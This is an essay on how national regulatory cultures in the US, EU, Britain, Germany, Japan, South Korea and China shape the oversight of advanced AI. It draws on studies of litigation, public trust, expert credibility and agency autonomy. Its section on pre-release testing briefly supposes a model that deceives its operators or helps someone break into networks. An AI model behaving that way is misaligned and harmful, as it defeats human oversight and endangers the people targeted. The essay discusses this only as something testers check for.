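# How national regulatory culture shapes the governance of advanced AI

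## What a regulatory style is

A regulatory style is the usual way a state makes, applies and enforces rules. It includes who decides, how formally they do it, and how people settle disputes about the outcome. Scholars of law and politics developed the idea mainly in the 1970s and 1980s, when they compared how rich democracies controlled pollution, inspected coal mines and tested medicines. They found that governments handled much the same problems in very different ways. The United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and China now face the newer problem of overseeing advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and each brings habits from regulating older fields.

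### The fight over Oakland harbour

Robert Kagan, a political scientist and legal scholar at Berkeley, based much of his account of American regulation on a dispute over where to put mud dredged from the Port of Oakland. In the 1970s the port began planning to deepen its harbour channels from 35 feet to 42 so that larger container ships could use them. The Los Angeles Times (1988), in *Fishermen Assail Dumping of Silt in Ocean*, reported that the dredging would bring up 7 million cubic yards of mud containing oil, grease and traces of heavy metals.

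The Army Corps of Engineers, the federal body that carries out harbour works, proposed dumping the mud near Alcatraz in San Francisco Bay. Others objected that the site was already dangerously full and that the dumping would hurt fisheries. Environmental groups wanted barges to carry the mud past the continental shelf, which the Corps considered too expensive and too hazardous. After months of argument, the Corps, the environmental groups, several state agencies and a statewide fishermen's federation agreed on an ocean site off Half Moon Bay for the first 500,000 cubic yards. The fishermen who worked those waters learned of the deal only afterwards and went to court.

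Federal and state courts then reached opposite results. The fishermen won an emergency injunction in federal court but lost it on appeal. On the night of 12 May 1988 a barge pushed past 30 small fishing boats and dropped the first load. The following Monday a state judge, acting on a separate suit by San Mateo County, ordered the dumping to stop. The port asked a federal judge to overturn that order, but he returned the case to the state court and left the ban in place, according to the Los Angeles Times item *The State* (1988). On 27 May a federal appeals court held that the Corps had not violated the National Environmental Policy Act, the main federal law on environmental review, according to ELR's summary of the case, *Half Moon Bay Fishermans' Mktg. Ass'n v. Carlucci* (1988). The ruling did little to help the port because the state case rested on a different legal argument. In July a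 state appeals court refused to let the dumping resume until the California Coastal Commission approved it, the Los Angeles Times reported.

In an essay published by the Niskanen Center, a think tank, the political scientists Thomas Burke and Jeb Barnes recount the rest of the dispute. The port next chose a site in the Sacramento–San Joaquin delta, and a local water agency sued over that too. The agency lost, but by then disposal had become so costly that the port halted the project. In 1992 the port won permission for a plan that put part of the mud in San Francisco Bay, where the Corps had originally wanted it, and the dredging ended in 1995. For years no court or agency had been able to make a final decision on a site. Burke and Barnes quote Kagan's conclusion that none of these proceedings definitively found the disposal plans dangerous.

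Oakland had plenty of rules, scientists and officials. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had judged the level of metals acceptable for ocean dumping, but a dissatisfied party could still take the question to another body under another law. A regulatory style is this pattern of who may decide, in what form, and who may reopen the decision.

Whether the pattern did harm is disputed. In *Rights, Politics, and Expertise*, Busch, Kirp and Schoenholz (1999), one of whom had once worked at the port, blamed the port at least as much as the lawsuits. They pointed out that port officials never asked for the public's opinion during the fifteen years it took to get the project through Congress. Once environmental groups did have a say, the parties found a way to use dredged mud to restore a wetland, at no greater cost than dumping it at sea. Kagan thought the American system would benefit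 from stronger officials, while Busch and colleagues preferred a balance in which courts and the public keep a large part. Yet they too conceded that authority over dredging was excessively fragmented and agreed that access to the courts was relatively easy, which is enough to identify the style.

### Style, culture and stringency

Two countries can have the same law but different regulatory styles. In *What Makes Uncle Sammy Sue?*, Kagan (1988) recounted a conversation with a Dutch representative of a transatlantic shipping line about damaged cargo. The law was virtually the same in Rotterdam and New York because both countries follow an international convention. But the representative said that disputes in New York led to much higher legal bills, and that the other side was more likely to refuse to compromise on the wording of the shipping document. The few Dutch lawyers and insurance executives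 Kagan asked agreed. This evidence is anecdotal and comes only from the Dutch side, but it illustrates what Kagan meant by style because the difference can't be explained by the law itself.

Regulatory culture is the set of shared expectations about officials, firms, experts and courts that sustains a regulatory style, such as whether a factory manager sees an inspector as a colleague or an opponent, or whether citizens expect a civil servant to be fair. Meidinger (1987), in *Regulatory Culture*, observed that scholars had adopted the term partly because they could not make sense of large parts of regulatory activity without it. But it is easy to use the term in a circular argument. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review's *Robert A. Kagan* (2013), gave the example of a researcher who judges a firm's management style partly from its spending on pollution control, then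 uses that style to explain why the firm performs well. Inferring a national culture from a country's lawsuits and then using that culture to explain them is circular in the same way. Kagan considered culture alongside two rival explanations, the costs and incentives that disputants face and the power of the groups that gain from existing practice.

Stringency, meaning how much a rule demands of those it covers, is also separate from the rule's legal form. *Introduction* (Arrington, 2025), the opening chapter of a book on law in South Korea and Japan, describes a sign at Oki Shrine in Hamamatsu that bans smoking on the grounds and cites Article 25 of Japan's Health Promotion Law. Although the article is law, it demands little of site managers, who have only an "obligation to endeavor" to protect people from smoke. Conversely, an official with wide discretion can ask a great deal of a firm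 in a private meeting, with no detailed rule behind the request. We therefore can't tell how much a country demands of AI developers just from knowing that it has passed "hard law" on AI.

### Kagan's four types

Kagan (2006), in *The Organization of Administrative Justice Systems*, classified how agencies make decisions along two dimensions. One is formality, the extent to which written legal rules determine the procedure and the decision. Japan's approach to smoking became more formal in 2018 when, as Arrington recounts, the government summed up the change as "from manners to rules". It had relied on smokers to be considerate, but now specified where people could smoke and what signs an establishment must post.

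The other dimension is how hierarchical or participatory the process is. In a more hierarchical process, a relatively insulated official is in control. In a more participatory one, the people and organisations subject to a decision have a real chance to argue with officials and influence them. Combining the two dimensions gives four types.

| | Informal: officials have wide discretion | Formal: detailed written rules bind the decision |
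|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical: an official controls the process | Expert or political judgment | Bureaucratic legalism |
| Participatory: the parties help shape the outcome | Negotiation or mediation | Adversarial legalism |

Under expert or political judgment, officials decide each case at their discretion, with few binding rules and little formal challenge. In many western European countries, a panel of government-appointed doctors decides whether an injured worker qualifies for certain benefits. The claimant has to trust the doctors, because a lawyer would have little to argue about.

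In bureaucratic legalism, a hierarchy of officials applies detailed written rules uniformly. Tax collection is the familiar example, since two people with the same income and deductions should owe the same amount, whichever official handles their returns.

Adversarial legalism also relies on formal rules, but Kagan defines it in The Regulatory Review's *Regulation in a Litigious State* as legal contestation that is "party-and-lawyer dominated", whether the aim is to make policy, carry it out or resolve a dispute. *Do Lawyers Cause Adversarial Legalism?* (Kagan 1993) also describes it as uncertain, because decisions vary and a later body may reverse them, so skilled advocacy can make a difference. The designers of California's scheme for injured workers meant it to pay insured benefits without costly legal conflict, but claimants' lawyers gradually turned it into an intensely adversarial system.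 A worker with a bad back might face opposing counsel under such a system, while another country might have a panel of doctors assess the same claim.

In negotiation or mediation, the parties settle a dispute on terms that no legal rule dictates. For example, a shopper might complain about a merchant to a consumer-protection office, where an official talks to both sides until they agree.

None of these labels is pejorative. In The Regulatory Review's *Kagan the Explorer* (2013), Burke and Barnes worried that readers were using "adversarial legalism" as shorthand for everything wrong with American law. They preferred to treat it as one structure of authority among others, which strengthens some people and weakens others. Kagan thinks a country's structure depends heavily on whom its people mistrust.

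Two other labels are common in writing on AI policy. One is consensual regulation, in which officials and regulated firms settle duties through repeated, mostly informal negotiation. It belongs in the lower left cell of the table, though the participants may be few. Britain's chief air-pollution inspectorate in the 1980s typically set its limits after private discussions with selected technical staff from companies and trade associations, as Kagan noted in 1988, and environmental groups were often absent.

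Agency-led governance, in which a specialised public body rather than a court or legislature takes most of the decisions, is harder to place. It usually belongs in the upper row, on the right if the agency has a thick rulebook and on the left if it relies on its specialists' judgment. Its position depends largely on the agency's bureaucratic autonomy, which is its freedom from political direction (independence) and from binding rules (discretion). Capacity is separate from both and covers the staff, skill, money, information and legal powers that an agency has for its task. Two agencies in the same cell can differ enormously in capacity.

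### Mixed systems

Kagan expected most real systems to combine the types or to run them in sequence. Applications for US federal disability benefits first go through bureaucratic legalism, in which officials apply detailed rules to written submissions from applicants and their doctors. Applicants who are refused can appeal and appear in person, often with a lawyer. The later stage can also change the earlier one. Under US federal law, parents of a disabled child meet school staff each year to negotiate a plan for the child. But the parents can appeal to a review panel and eventually to a court, and Kagan reports that the yearly meetings have often become formal and legalistic in anticipation of an appeal.

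The mix also varies by industry. Parrillo (2025), in *Why Do Some U.S. Industries Sue Their Regulator Routinely ...?*, searched court dockets from 2013 to 2021 for every challenge that a major federal health-and-safety regulator faced from its principal industry. Suits were few and marginal under two conditions: companies expected to deal with the same regulator indefinitely, so they valued its goodwill, and the agency's mission matched their commercial interest, as when it protected their own customers. In some parts of American government, experts decide almost unchallenged. Burke and Barnes name air crash investigation and interest rate setting as examples.

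Even specialists can misjudge how litigious a system is. Coglianese checked court records and found that roughly 80 per cent of the EPA's regulations were never litigated, whereas the accepted view had been that interest groups challenged 80 per cent of them in court. A national style is a tendency, visible mainly in comparison with other countries, and individual agencies and firms can vary a good deal within it.

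Kagan drew his table mainly from democracies, comparing mostly American examples with Britain, Japan and western Europe. The participatory row applies only where a citizen or company can contest an official's decision with some chance of changing it. Where a ruling party has authority over both the agencies and the courts, fewer decisions fit that row, and the upper left cell has to cover everything from a physician's opinion to a party instruction.

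### The five tasks of AI oversight

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Its developers run vast amounts of text and other data through a program that adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, then train it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. The same model can draft a letter, write software or help plan a laboratory experiment, so regulators can learn much less from its intended use than they can from that of a medicine or a lift. Laws often define frontier models by the computation used in training because developers can estimate it before anyone knows what the finished model can do, although the measure is rough and quickly becomes outdated.

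Overseeing advanced AI models involves five tasks under any regulatory style: setting duties, obtaining information, testing, stopping a release, and repairing harm. Styles differ in who does each task.

Setting duties means deciding what developers owe the public, such as checking a model for dangerous abilities, guarding its weights against theft or reporting serious incidents. A legislature can write these duties into a statute, an agency can spell them out in detailed rules, and officials and firms can agree on them in a code of practice. Courts can also develop them afterwards, one lawsuit at a time. In a federation, the levels of government first dispute which of them decides. At Oakland, a federal ruling favoured the dumping while the state banned it. Congress could prevent a similar clash over AI through pre-emption, the overriding of US state law by federal law.

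The companies hold most of the information an overseer needs, including how they trained the model, what their own tests found, and what has gone wrong in use. An overseer with no power to demand this information depends on what the companies volunteer. The information also needs to be recent. The Half Moon Bay fishermen were angry that the Corps relied on environmental data more than ten years old. With frontier models, a report from last year may describe a product that the company has already replaced.

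Pre-release testing examines a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before a company offers it to the public. Testers might ask whether the model can help somebody break into a computer network, or whether it deceives the people who operate it. They need access to the model, the skill to probe it, and a method that others accept, because without one the parties can dispute the test as well as the result. Oakland's regulators lacked an agreed method for testing dredged mud. *Water Resources* (1989), a report by GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, recommended that the Army and the EPA agree on how to test dredged material for toxicity. The revised manual, published in 1991, prescribed a standard test animal, a small crustacean called an amphipod, and lengthened one exposure test from 10 days to 28 for certain contaminants.

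Somebody must also have the power to stop a release and use it in time. A company that runs a model on its own servers can still withdraw it after release. Once the company has published the weights, anybody may have copied them, and no order will bring the copies back. At Oakland, many people could halt the barges, but hardly anyone could permanently clear them to proceed. Under the opposite arrangement, a company can release its model unless an official steps in first, so the official has to act quickly.

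Repairing harm comes after release. It includes making the company fix or withdraw the model, compensating the people it hurt and punishing violations. Courts can do this through damages suits, and agencies through orders and fines, but either way someone has to trace the harm to its source. The Half Moon Bay fishermen could name the barge and estimate what they stood to lose, because their catch from those waters had brought in $5 million the year before. If an attacker used an AI model to break into a hospital's network, the hospital would first have to find out which model it was, then show how much of the blame lay with the model's developer, the business that offered it to customers and the attacker.

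## How trust and mistrust shape the way a state regulates

A legislature that creates a regulator has to decide how far to trust it. In explaining why regulatory styles differ, Kagan treated political mistrust of the agency as the overarching influence, and he discussed levels of trust ranging from almost complete faith in officials to almost none. He also listed other influences, such as an agency's workload and legal powers, and thought it was too early for a full theory.

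### From faith in experts to the right to sue

Legislators can't foresee every case, so they hand difficult subjects to specialists who will collect evidence and learn from experience. Under this approach, called expert judgment, legislators leave the specialists free to decide for as long as they trust them. Kagan drew an example from Christopher Jewell's study of welfare offices in Sweden, Germany and California. Swedish national law set out little more than general principles, and professionally trained caseworkers in Malmö consulted one another and tailored the aid to each client.

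People may lose trust in the officials who handle individual cases. National politicians suspect that local staff ignore their goals, companies suspect that a competitor gets special treatment, and the public may suspect dishonesty. The usual remedy is detailed rules, which produce bureaucratic legalism. Rules give politicians more control over results, and they let officials point to a text when they have to refuse somebody. California's welfare offices, for example, paid set amounts based on household size, and caseworkers had no authority to give more to a family with unusual needs. Jewell traced the set payments to a fundamental distrust of front-line workers.

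Detailed rules aren't always a sign of mistrust. In Bremen, Jewell found senior career officials administering an elaborate body of welfare regulations, and their long training in interpreting it gave them considerable authority. Unlike the Californian rulebook, which replaced officials' judgment, the German one guided officials whom the state trusted.

Adversarial legalism requires a deeper mistrust, in which people doubt that the bureaucracy will apply even clear rules sensibly or faithfully. Kagan thought this most likely where political power is divided. Suppose one party controls the US Congress and passes a law on pollution. A president from the other party, either now or after the next election, may appoint the head of the agency that enforces it, and that person may quietly leave it unenforced. The legislators protect themselves by giving citizens, companies and advocacy groups the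 right to sue the agency, so that private lawyers and judges enforce the law for them. Parliamentary majorities in western Europe need this protection less, because they usually control the government too and new governments there do not routinely replace all the top officials.

Mistrust of an agency tends to produce more mistrust. American welfare offices once employed trained social workers. In the 1960s, lawyers for welfare claimants challenged the social workers' decisions and won the right to formal hearings. Conservative politicians, afraid of the cost, responded with tighter rules and audits, and the agencies eventually replaced the social workers with clerks. Kagan described a vicious circle in which legislatures give a mistrusted agency less money and more rules. Its officials then follow the rules literally because that is safest, which makes them look even less professional.

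Trust between inspectors and companies also matters, and it can vary within a single agency. The federal office that regulates strip mining had the same rules in Montana and West Virginia. In Montana, inspectors often visited a few large companies that cared about their reputations, and issued few citations. In West Virginia, they dealt with many small, often uncooperative operators and applied the rules to the letter. Frontier AI developers are few and large, like the Montana mining companies. This would favour regulatory discretion if the regulator could check developers' statements as easily as an inspector can revisit a mine.

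### Kritzer's objection

In *American Adversarialism*, the political scientist Herbert Kritzer (2004) reviewed Kagan's earlier book, which set out much of this explanation. He accepted that adversarial legalism is real but found the account of its causes unsatisfying. If divided power and mistrust of government produce American litigation, other countries should have more of it than they do. Canada and Germany are also federations, and trust in government was as low as 30 per cent in France in a 2002 Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion poll. Kritzer wanted to know which conditions were necessary and whether any was sufficient. He suspected that Americans stand out for their faith in law and courts, which probably goes back to the country's founding.

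Kritzer also doubted Kagan's timing, which placed the great expansion of adversarial legalism in the last third of the twentieth century. He found that the median federal trial lengthened only from one day in 1960 to two in 2000, and he cited historical studies in which litigation in the 1960s and 1970s was no heavier than in some earlier periods. A recent loss of trust can't explain a habit of litigation that old, although a long tradition of mistrust might.

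The argument concerns the combination of low trust and divided power, so France and Germany weaken it less than they first seem to. France has low trust but a centralised state, while Germany divides power but trusts its trained officials a good deal. The argument is still very hard to test, because the combination has only one full example.

The European Union is a partial second case, which Kagan also examined. Authority there is split among the Commission, the Council, the Parliament, the Court of Justice and the member states, while mad cow disease and a French scandal over HIV-contaminated blood had weakened trust in officials. As his argument would suggest, EU laws had acquired strict goals and deadlines that people could enforce in court. One study found that in the 1980s opponents challenged land-use decisions in court almost as often in Montpellier and Freiburg as in New Haven, Connecticut.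 Yet Kagan expected Europe to stop well short of the American pattern, because few of its lawyers worked for a share of the winnings and large verdicts were rare. When Germany created a securities regulator on the American model, it left out the shareholder class actions that account for most enforcement in the United States.

This leaves a narrower claim, that mistrust and divided power lead politicians to limit what officials can decide alone. Whether those limits take the form of lawsuits depends on the courts and lawyers available, and on whether people trust judges more than they trust officials. Kritzer's point about faith in the courts applies here, because somebody who mistrusts every public institution has little reason to sue.

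### Why distrustful people want more regulation

That argument is about mistrust of officials. In *Regulation and Distrust* (2010), Aghion, Algan and two other economists studied a broader kind, citizens' distrust of one another and of business. They tried to explain why people in countries with bad governments so often want more government.

Their model begins with families, who raise their children to be either civic or uncivic. Each person then learns how much they could produce as an entrepreneur, with every amount between 0 and 1 equally likely. An uncivic entrepreneur also harms everyone else, perhaps by polluting or selling dangerous goods. The economists set this harm, *e*, above 1, so it always exceeds what the entrepreneur produces. Society then votes on whether new businesses should need an official's permission.

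The officials come from the same population. A civic official can't tell good applicants from bad and so refuses them all. An uncivic official sells permission, and the most profitable bribe is 1/2, since a higher one would drive away too many applicants. Civic applicants won't pay. A regulated business therefore opens only when an uncivic entrepreneur who can produce more than 1/2 meets an uncivic official.

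Let α be the civic share of the population. Ignoring a very small productivity bonus for civic people, average welfare is

Free entry: A = 1/2 − (1 − α)*e*

Regulated entry: R = 1/2 × (1 − α)² × (3/4 − *e*)

The society chooses free entry when A is greater than R, which happens only when α is above a threshold. If *e* is 1.5, for example, the threshold is about 63 per cent. In a society that is 80 per cent civic, free entry yields 0.20 per person and regulation slightly less than zero, so voters choose free entry. If only 40 per cent are civic, free entry yields −0.40 and regulation −0.135. Voters then choose regulation, even though they know many officials take bribes, because officials still keep some harmful businesses out. They would prefer even more control, since a complete ban would reduce the loss to zero.

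The vote in turn affects how parents raise their children. Under regulation, uncivic people can collect bribes and buy their way into business, so an uncivic upbringing gives children an advantage. Under free entry, a civic upbringing gives them a slight advantage. The model therefore has two stable outcomes: either everybody is civic and nobody needs permission to open a business, or everybody is uncivic and entry is heavily regulated. The civic outcome depends on the slight advantage for civic people, without which parents would be indifferent, but Aghion and colleagues got similar results from a version in which civic people gain by cooperating.

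To compare the model with real countries, the economists used the World Values Survey, which asks people whether most others can be trusted or whether "you need to be very careful". They compared the share giving the distrustful answer with the number of steps needed to open a business legally in 1999. Across up to 57 countries, distrust accounted for about a third of the variation in entry rules. After adjusting for income, education and population, they found a coefficient of 1.431 on distrust, using the natural logarithm of the number of steps. If 40 per cent of people distrust others in one country and 70 per cent do in an otherwise similar one, the more distrustful country would therefore have about 54 per cent more steps (exp(0.3 × 1.431) ≈ 1.54), or roughly fifteen instead of ten.

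Surveys of individuals show the same pattern. Within a country, people who distrusted others were more likely to think competition is harmful and to want the government to take more responsibility. In formerly communist countries, distrust of others raised the probability of preferring a planned economy by four percentage points, twice as much as unemployment did.

The evidence that regulation causes distrust is weaker. Aghion and colleagues treated the end of communism as a test, since it suddenly loosened state control in societies where trust was already low. Between 1990 and 2000, distrust of civil servants rose there by about 12 percentage points relative to the mostly rich members of the OECD. But the relative increases in distrust of other people and of companies were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The economists also acknowledged that cause and effect are hard to separate,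 because European colonists who took their legal traditions abroad may have taken their beliefs with them.

The link between distrust and entry rules disappears among poor countries. Aghion and colleagues pointed to formerly communist states, where distrust was high and regulation low, and argued that these had not yet reached equilibrium. That may be true, but the same explanation could be given for almost any country that didn't fit the pattern. Distrust is also less strongly linked to employment law, where Finland, Norway and Sweden combine high trust with rigid rules.

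For AI, the larger difficulty is that the number of steps to open a business measures how hard it is to enter a market, while risk rules govern how safely a company must behave once it is there. A country can let anyone start a chemical company within a day and still regulate its emissions strictly. A law requiring official approval before the release of a frontier model would resemble the entry rules in the study, but a duty to report accidents would not.

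The study also differs from Kagan on the United States. It counts the English-speaking countries as trusting, with few controls on new businesses, while he presents America as especially mistrustful. Both can be right, because Americans may trust strangers more readily than they trust civil servants.

### How publics judge experts

So far this section has treated trust as something a country has more or less of. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology at Harvard, asked instead what makes a public believe an expert. In *Designs on Nature* (2005), she compared the politics of biotechnology in the United States, Britain and Germany. She uses the term "civic epistemology" for a society's established ways of testing the knowledge behind public decisions.

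In her account, Americans start from distrust. Opposing interests bring their own experts, agencies defend themselves with numbers and formal analysis, and claims gain credibility by surviving public attack. The dispute over Oakland's mud followed this pattern.

In Britain, credibility belongs more to individuals who have shown good judgment in public service. The philosopher Mary Warnock chaired a committee on human embryology whose 1984 report proposed allowing research on embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation, and Parliament adopted the limit in 1990. Public figures can easily lose this credibility. Also in 1990, the agriculture minister John Gummer offered his young daughter a hamburger on camera to show that British beef was safe. Six years later, the government announced a probable link between mad cow disease and a fatal human illness.

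Germans base their trust more on the institution and each expert's role in it. A committee is credible when its members represent all the relevant points of view and reason their way to a common position, often in private. Outsiders then have little opportunity to reopen the matter.

Jasanoff's evidence comes from detailed case histories in one field, and she identified each country's habits partly from the controversies those habits are supposed to explain, so Coglianese's warning about circular uses of culture applies here too. Still, Jasanoff's comparison bears on what kind of safety test a public would accept, which the other two accounts leave out.

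### Whom people trust to regulate AI

Recent polls let us work out what to expect for AI under each account. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey in 25 countries that asked people whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) reports a 2025 Ipsos poll on whether people trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly.

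| Share who trust their own country or government to regulate AI, 2025 | Pew survey | Ipsos survey |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 70% | 49% |
| United Kingdom | 57% | 39% |
| South Korea | 55% | 46% |
| United States | 44% | 31% |
| Japan | 41% | 32% |

The levels of trust are unreliable, since Pew's figure for Argentina was 33 per cent and Ipsos's was 61. But both surveys put Germany first among these five countries and the United States and Japan last. About a fifth of Japanese respondents in the Pew survey were unsure, so Japan's low figure reflects uncertainty as well as distrust.

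Some of this trust is also partisan. Poushter and colleagues found that 54 per cent of Republicans and Republican leaners trusted the United States to regulate AI, against 36 per cent of Democrats and Democratic leaners, while a Republican was president. In most of the countries surveyed, supporters of the governing party were more trusting. A change of government could therefore shift these numbers quickly, whereas a lasting regulatory culture should be more stable.

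Neither table column covers China, but *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) does. It reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. In China, over 90 per cent had at least moderate confidence in big technology companies to develop and use AI in the public interest, and a clear majority thought existing safeguards sufficient. In the United States and Britain, no more than 60 per cent had that much confidence in the companies, and at most a third thought the rules adequate. People living under an authoritarian government may be careful about what they tell a pollster. Across all the countries, 83 per cent of respondents did not know of any law or policy on AI where they lived, so their views on whether the rules are adequate can hardly be based on the rules themselves.

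Kagan's argument, applied to these figures, leads to fairly definite expectations. Americans combine low trust with divided power, so Congress should be reluctant to give an AI agency wide discretion, and much of the regulation should happen through lawsuits. Britain has more trust and a Parliament that usually backs the government, which should leave officials free to use their judgment. Germans might accept similar discretion, but their main AI law comes from the European Union, where authority is fragmented and trust is uneven. In the Pew survey, 71 per cent of Germans but only 38 per cent of Greeks trusted the EU to regulate AI. This mix of fragmented authority and uneven trust points to detailed rules, with fewer lawsuits than in America. South Korea elects its president and legislature separately and has middling trust, so it could favour either detailed rules or official discretion.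 In China, legislators don't need to guard against a rival party's appointees, but leaders in Beijing may still mistrust local officials and bind them with central rules.

The model in *Regulation and Distrust* concerns what the public wants. It implies that Americans who distrust their government would still want it to do more about AI, because they also distrust the companies. A survey of 1,330 adult citizens by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in February and March 2026 is consistent with this. In it, 65 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. The model also fits India, where confidence in technology companies was above 90 per cent and Gillespie and colleagues found that only 48 per cent thought AI regulation necessary, the lowest share of any country. But the model assumes that a vote turns the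 majority's preference into law. A divided legislature can block that preference, and China has no such vote.

Jasanoff's comparison suggests that Americans would want rival testers and published scores that anyone can challenge, that the British would trust a small group of respected specialists who had examined the model themselves, and that Germans would want a committee that included companies, researchers, unions and civic groups. None of these polls measured what evidence people would believe, so they can't confirm or refute this.

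Japan is the hardest case for the mistrust argument. Its public trusts the government to handle AI only slightly more than Americans trust theirs, but its parliamentary system concentrates power. Together, these should produce detailed, binding rules applied by officials. If Japan instead asks AI companies for little more than a sincere effort, as it asks of shrines under its smoking law, something other than public trust must explain the choice.

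## How independent and capable agencies change what a state can do

Trust affects how much power politicians give an agency, but what the agency can do with that power also depends on its independence from politicians, its discretion under the rules and its capacity. An agency can have some of these without the others. For example, a tax office may be skilled and free of political interference but have little discretion, because the tax code determines most of its decisions.

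### Why the best degree of autonomy varies

In *What Is Governance?* (2013), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama proposed judging the quality of government by looking at capacity and autonomy together. He wanted a method that would work for both democracies and dictatorships. He rejected using results such as school test scores, because they depend on families as well as officials.

In his definition, an agency's autonomy depends on how many instructions politicians give it and how specific they are. A defence ministry has a lot of autonomy if its only instruction is to buy an advanced fighter aircraft, but much less if the legislature also insists that the contractors create jobs in particular districts. Instructions can also conflict. Amtrak, the American passenger railway, could become profitable if Congress did not also require it to serve thinly populated areas.

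Fukuyama suggested that the quality of government first rises and then falls as its agencies gain autonomy. An agency with no autonomy can't respond to situations its rules don't cover, while one with complete autonomy sets its own goals, as the German military did when it took over foreign policy before the First World War and the Japanese military did before the Second.

The best level of autonomy for an agency depends on its capacity. Strict rules limit the damage that incompetent political appointees can do, but they mostly get in the way of well-trained professionals. This would explain why development agencies advise poor countries to reduce officials' discretion while reformers in rich countries often want to increase it. Fukuyama tentatively put the United States among the countries with too many rules for their capacity, and China and Nigeria among those with too much discretion.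 He thought Chinese officials should still end up with far more autonomy than Nigerian officials because they are more capable.

He had no data to support these placements, and he warned that national averages can mislead. For example, he thought India's spectrum auction agency needed stricter rules after a scandal, while Hyderabad's water authority needed relief from conflicting instructions.

The curve also helps explain why Kagan's vicious circle of mistrust is so hard to break. Tighter rules are a sensible response to a weakened agency, even when the legislature's own budget cuts helped weaken it. Fukuyama noted that capacity takes a long time to build, whereas politicians can change the rules fairly quickly.

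*Defining Bureaucratic Autonomy*, a later review of the research, uses American experience to identify five ways politicians grant or limit an agency's autonomy. These include procedures the agency must follow before it acts, review of its decisions afterwards, and the power to appoint and remove officials. Other democracies combine them differently, and some rely on stronger review afterwards instead of elaborate procedures beforehand. If an AI agency had to consult the public before adopting each new safety test, its tests could fall behind the technology. If its decisions were reviewed afterwards instead, it could adopt each test at once and defend it if someone objected.

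### A test in Brazil

Katherine Bersch and Fukuyama tested the theory in *Calibrating autonomy*, which treats independence and discretion separately. They expected an agency's work to improve steadily with more independence, but to be best with a moderate amount of discretion. They also expected the agency's capacity to alter both relationships.

The researchers chose Brazil because its federal agencies range from highly professional to incompetent, so they could compare agencies without also comparing countries. In 2018 they surveyed more than 3,200 federal officials, asking how independent their agencies were, how much discretion they had and how well they performed. *Two Faces of Autonomy*, a summary from Fukuyama's research centre at Stanford (CDDRL), reports that about 60 per cent of respondents were political appointees and the rest civil servants. The survey left out soldiers, teachers,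 nurses and local police.

Bersch and Fukuyama measured capacity using administrative records on about 325,000 public servants in the 95 most important federal agencies. Their measure combined an agency's resources, salaries, the length of its officials' careers and the share of staff in core or expert jobs. They also adjusted for agency size and budget, and for a respondent's party membership, type of appointment, gender and years of service.

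Officials who saw their agency as more independent also rated its work more highly, and the relationship was roughly linear. As expected, ratings were lower where officials saw too little discretion and also where they saw too much, especially in agencies with low capacity.

The main weakness is that the same people rated both autonomy and performance. An official who is happy at work may rate the agency highly on both, which would produce a straight-line relationship between independence and performance even if independence had no effect. That explanation works less well for discretion, where performance ratings rose and then fell, but Bersch and Fukuyama call that finding only "initial evidence". Brazilian politics may also have affected the result. Brazil's governments are coalitions of many parties, so an agency without independence may face pressure from several at once. In a country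 where one party governs, political direction could be more coherent and do less harm.

### How agencies earn autonomy

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, argues that agencies can win autonomy for themselves as well as receive it from politicians. His book *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) examines the US Post Office and the Forest Service in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Both agencies developed programmes that Congress had not spelled out and built support among very different groups of citizens and businesses. This made overruling them politically risky, so politicians often deferred to them.

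Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010) applied the idea to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator. Carpenter defined an agency's reputation as what its audiences, such as doctors, companies, scientists and members of Congress, believe about its abilities and purpose. An agency may be known for technical skill, getting results, protecting people or following fair procedures, and its reputation can be strong in one of these areas and weak in another.

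The FDA began with little power. A 1906 law let the federal government act against a drug only once it was on sale. In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about a hundred people, and the next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. In 1960 an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, refused to clear a sedative called thalidomide without better evidence. The drug turned out to have caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, and Kelsey became a national hero. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe. Carpenter argued that FDA officials had already been asking for such proof, so the law partly confirmed a power they had built through practice.

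Reputation also affects how companies behave, because a drug company usually has other products in development and a regulator that trusts it may approve them sooner. But an agency that depends on its reputation has a reason to be too cautious, because the public can identify the victims of a dangerous drug it approved much more easily than the people who died waiting for a good one.

A reputation is hard to measure separately from the autonomy it is supposed to explain, and the FDA had decades to build one. Still, Carpenter's account adds to the curve the possibility that capacity helps an agency gain autonomy only if people outside the agency can see its work.

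### Why an FDA for AI would be difficult

In 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told a congressional hearing that AI needed a regulator like the FDA, and others proposed licences for developing or releasing powerful models. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examined whether the FDA's approach would work for AI. They call this approach "approval regulation", in which the regulator requires a company to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead.

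The method depends on tying the regulator's power to block a product to the product's test results. Because the company needs a favourable decision, the regulator can dictate how the company runs the tests. The regulator also usually demands more evidence than the company would want for itself, so the company tests more than it otherwise would. A law that only requires companies to report test results doesn't create this incentive, and neither does a government's power to block a product when there is no settled test for it.

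In the summer of 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to block two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. The department also houses the government's AI testers, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that their evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision.

Approval regulation works for medicines partly because a drug's molecule stays the same after approval, so the regulator can combine the experiences of thousands of patients. With AI, it is harder to say what the regulator has approved, because a customer can train a model further on new data or connect it to software that lets it carry out long tasks. Either change can make the model more dangerous. Requiring a new approval for every change would give the regulator an enormous workload, but if no change required one, the approval might soon describe a product that nobody was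 using.

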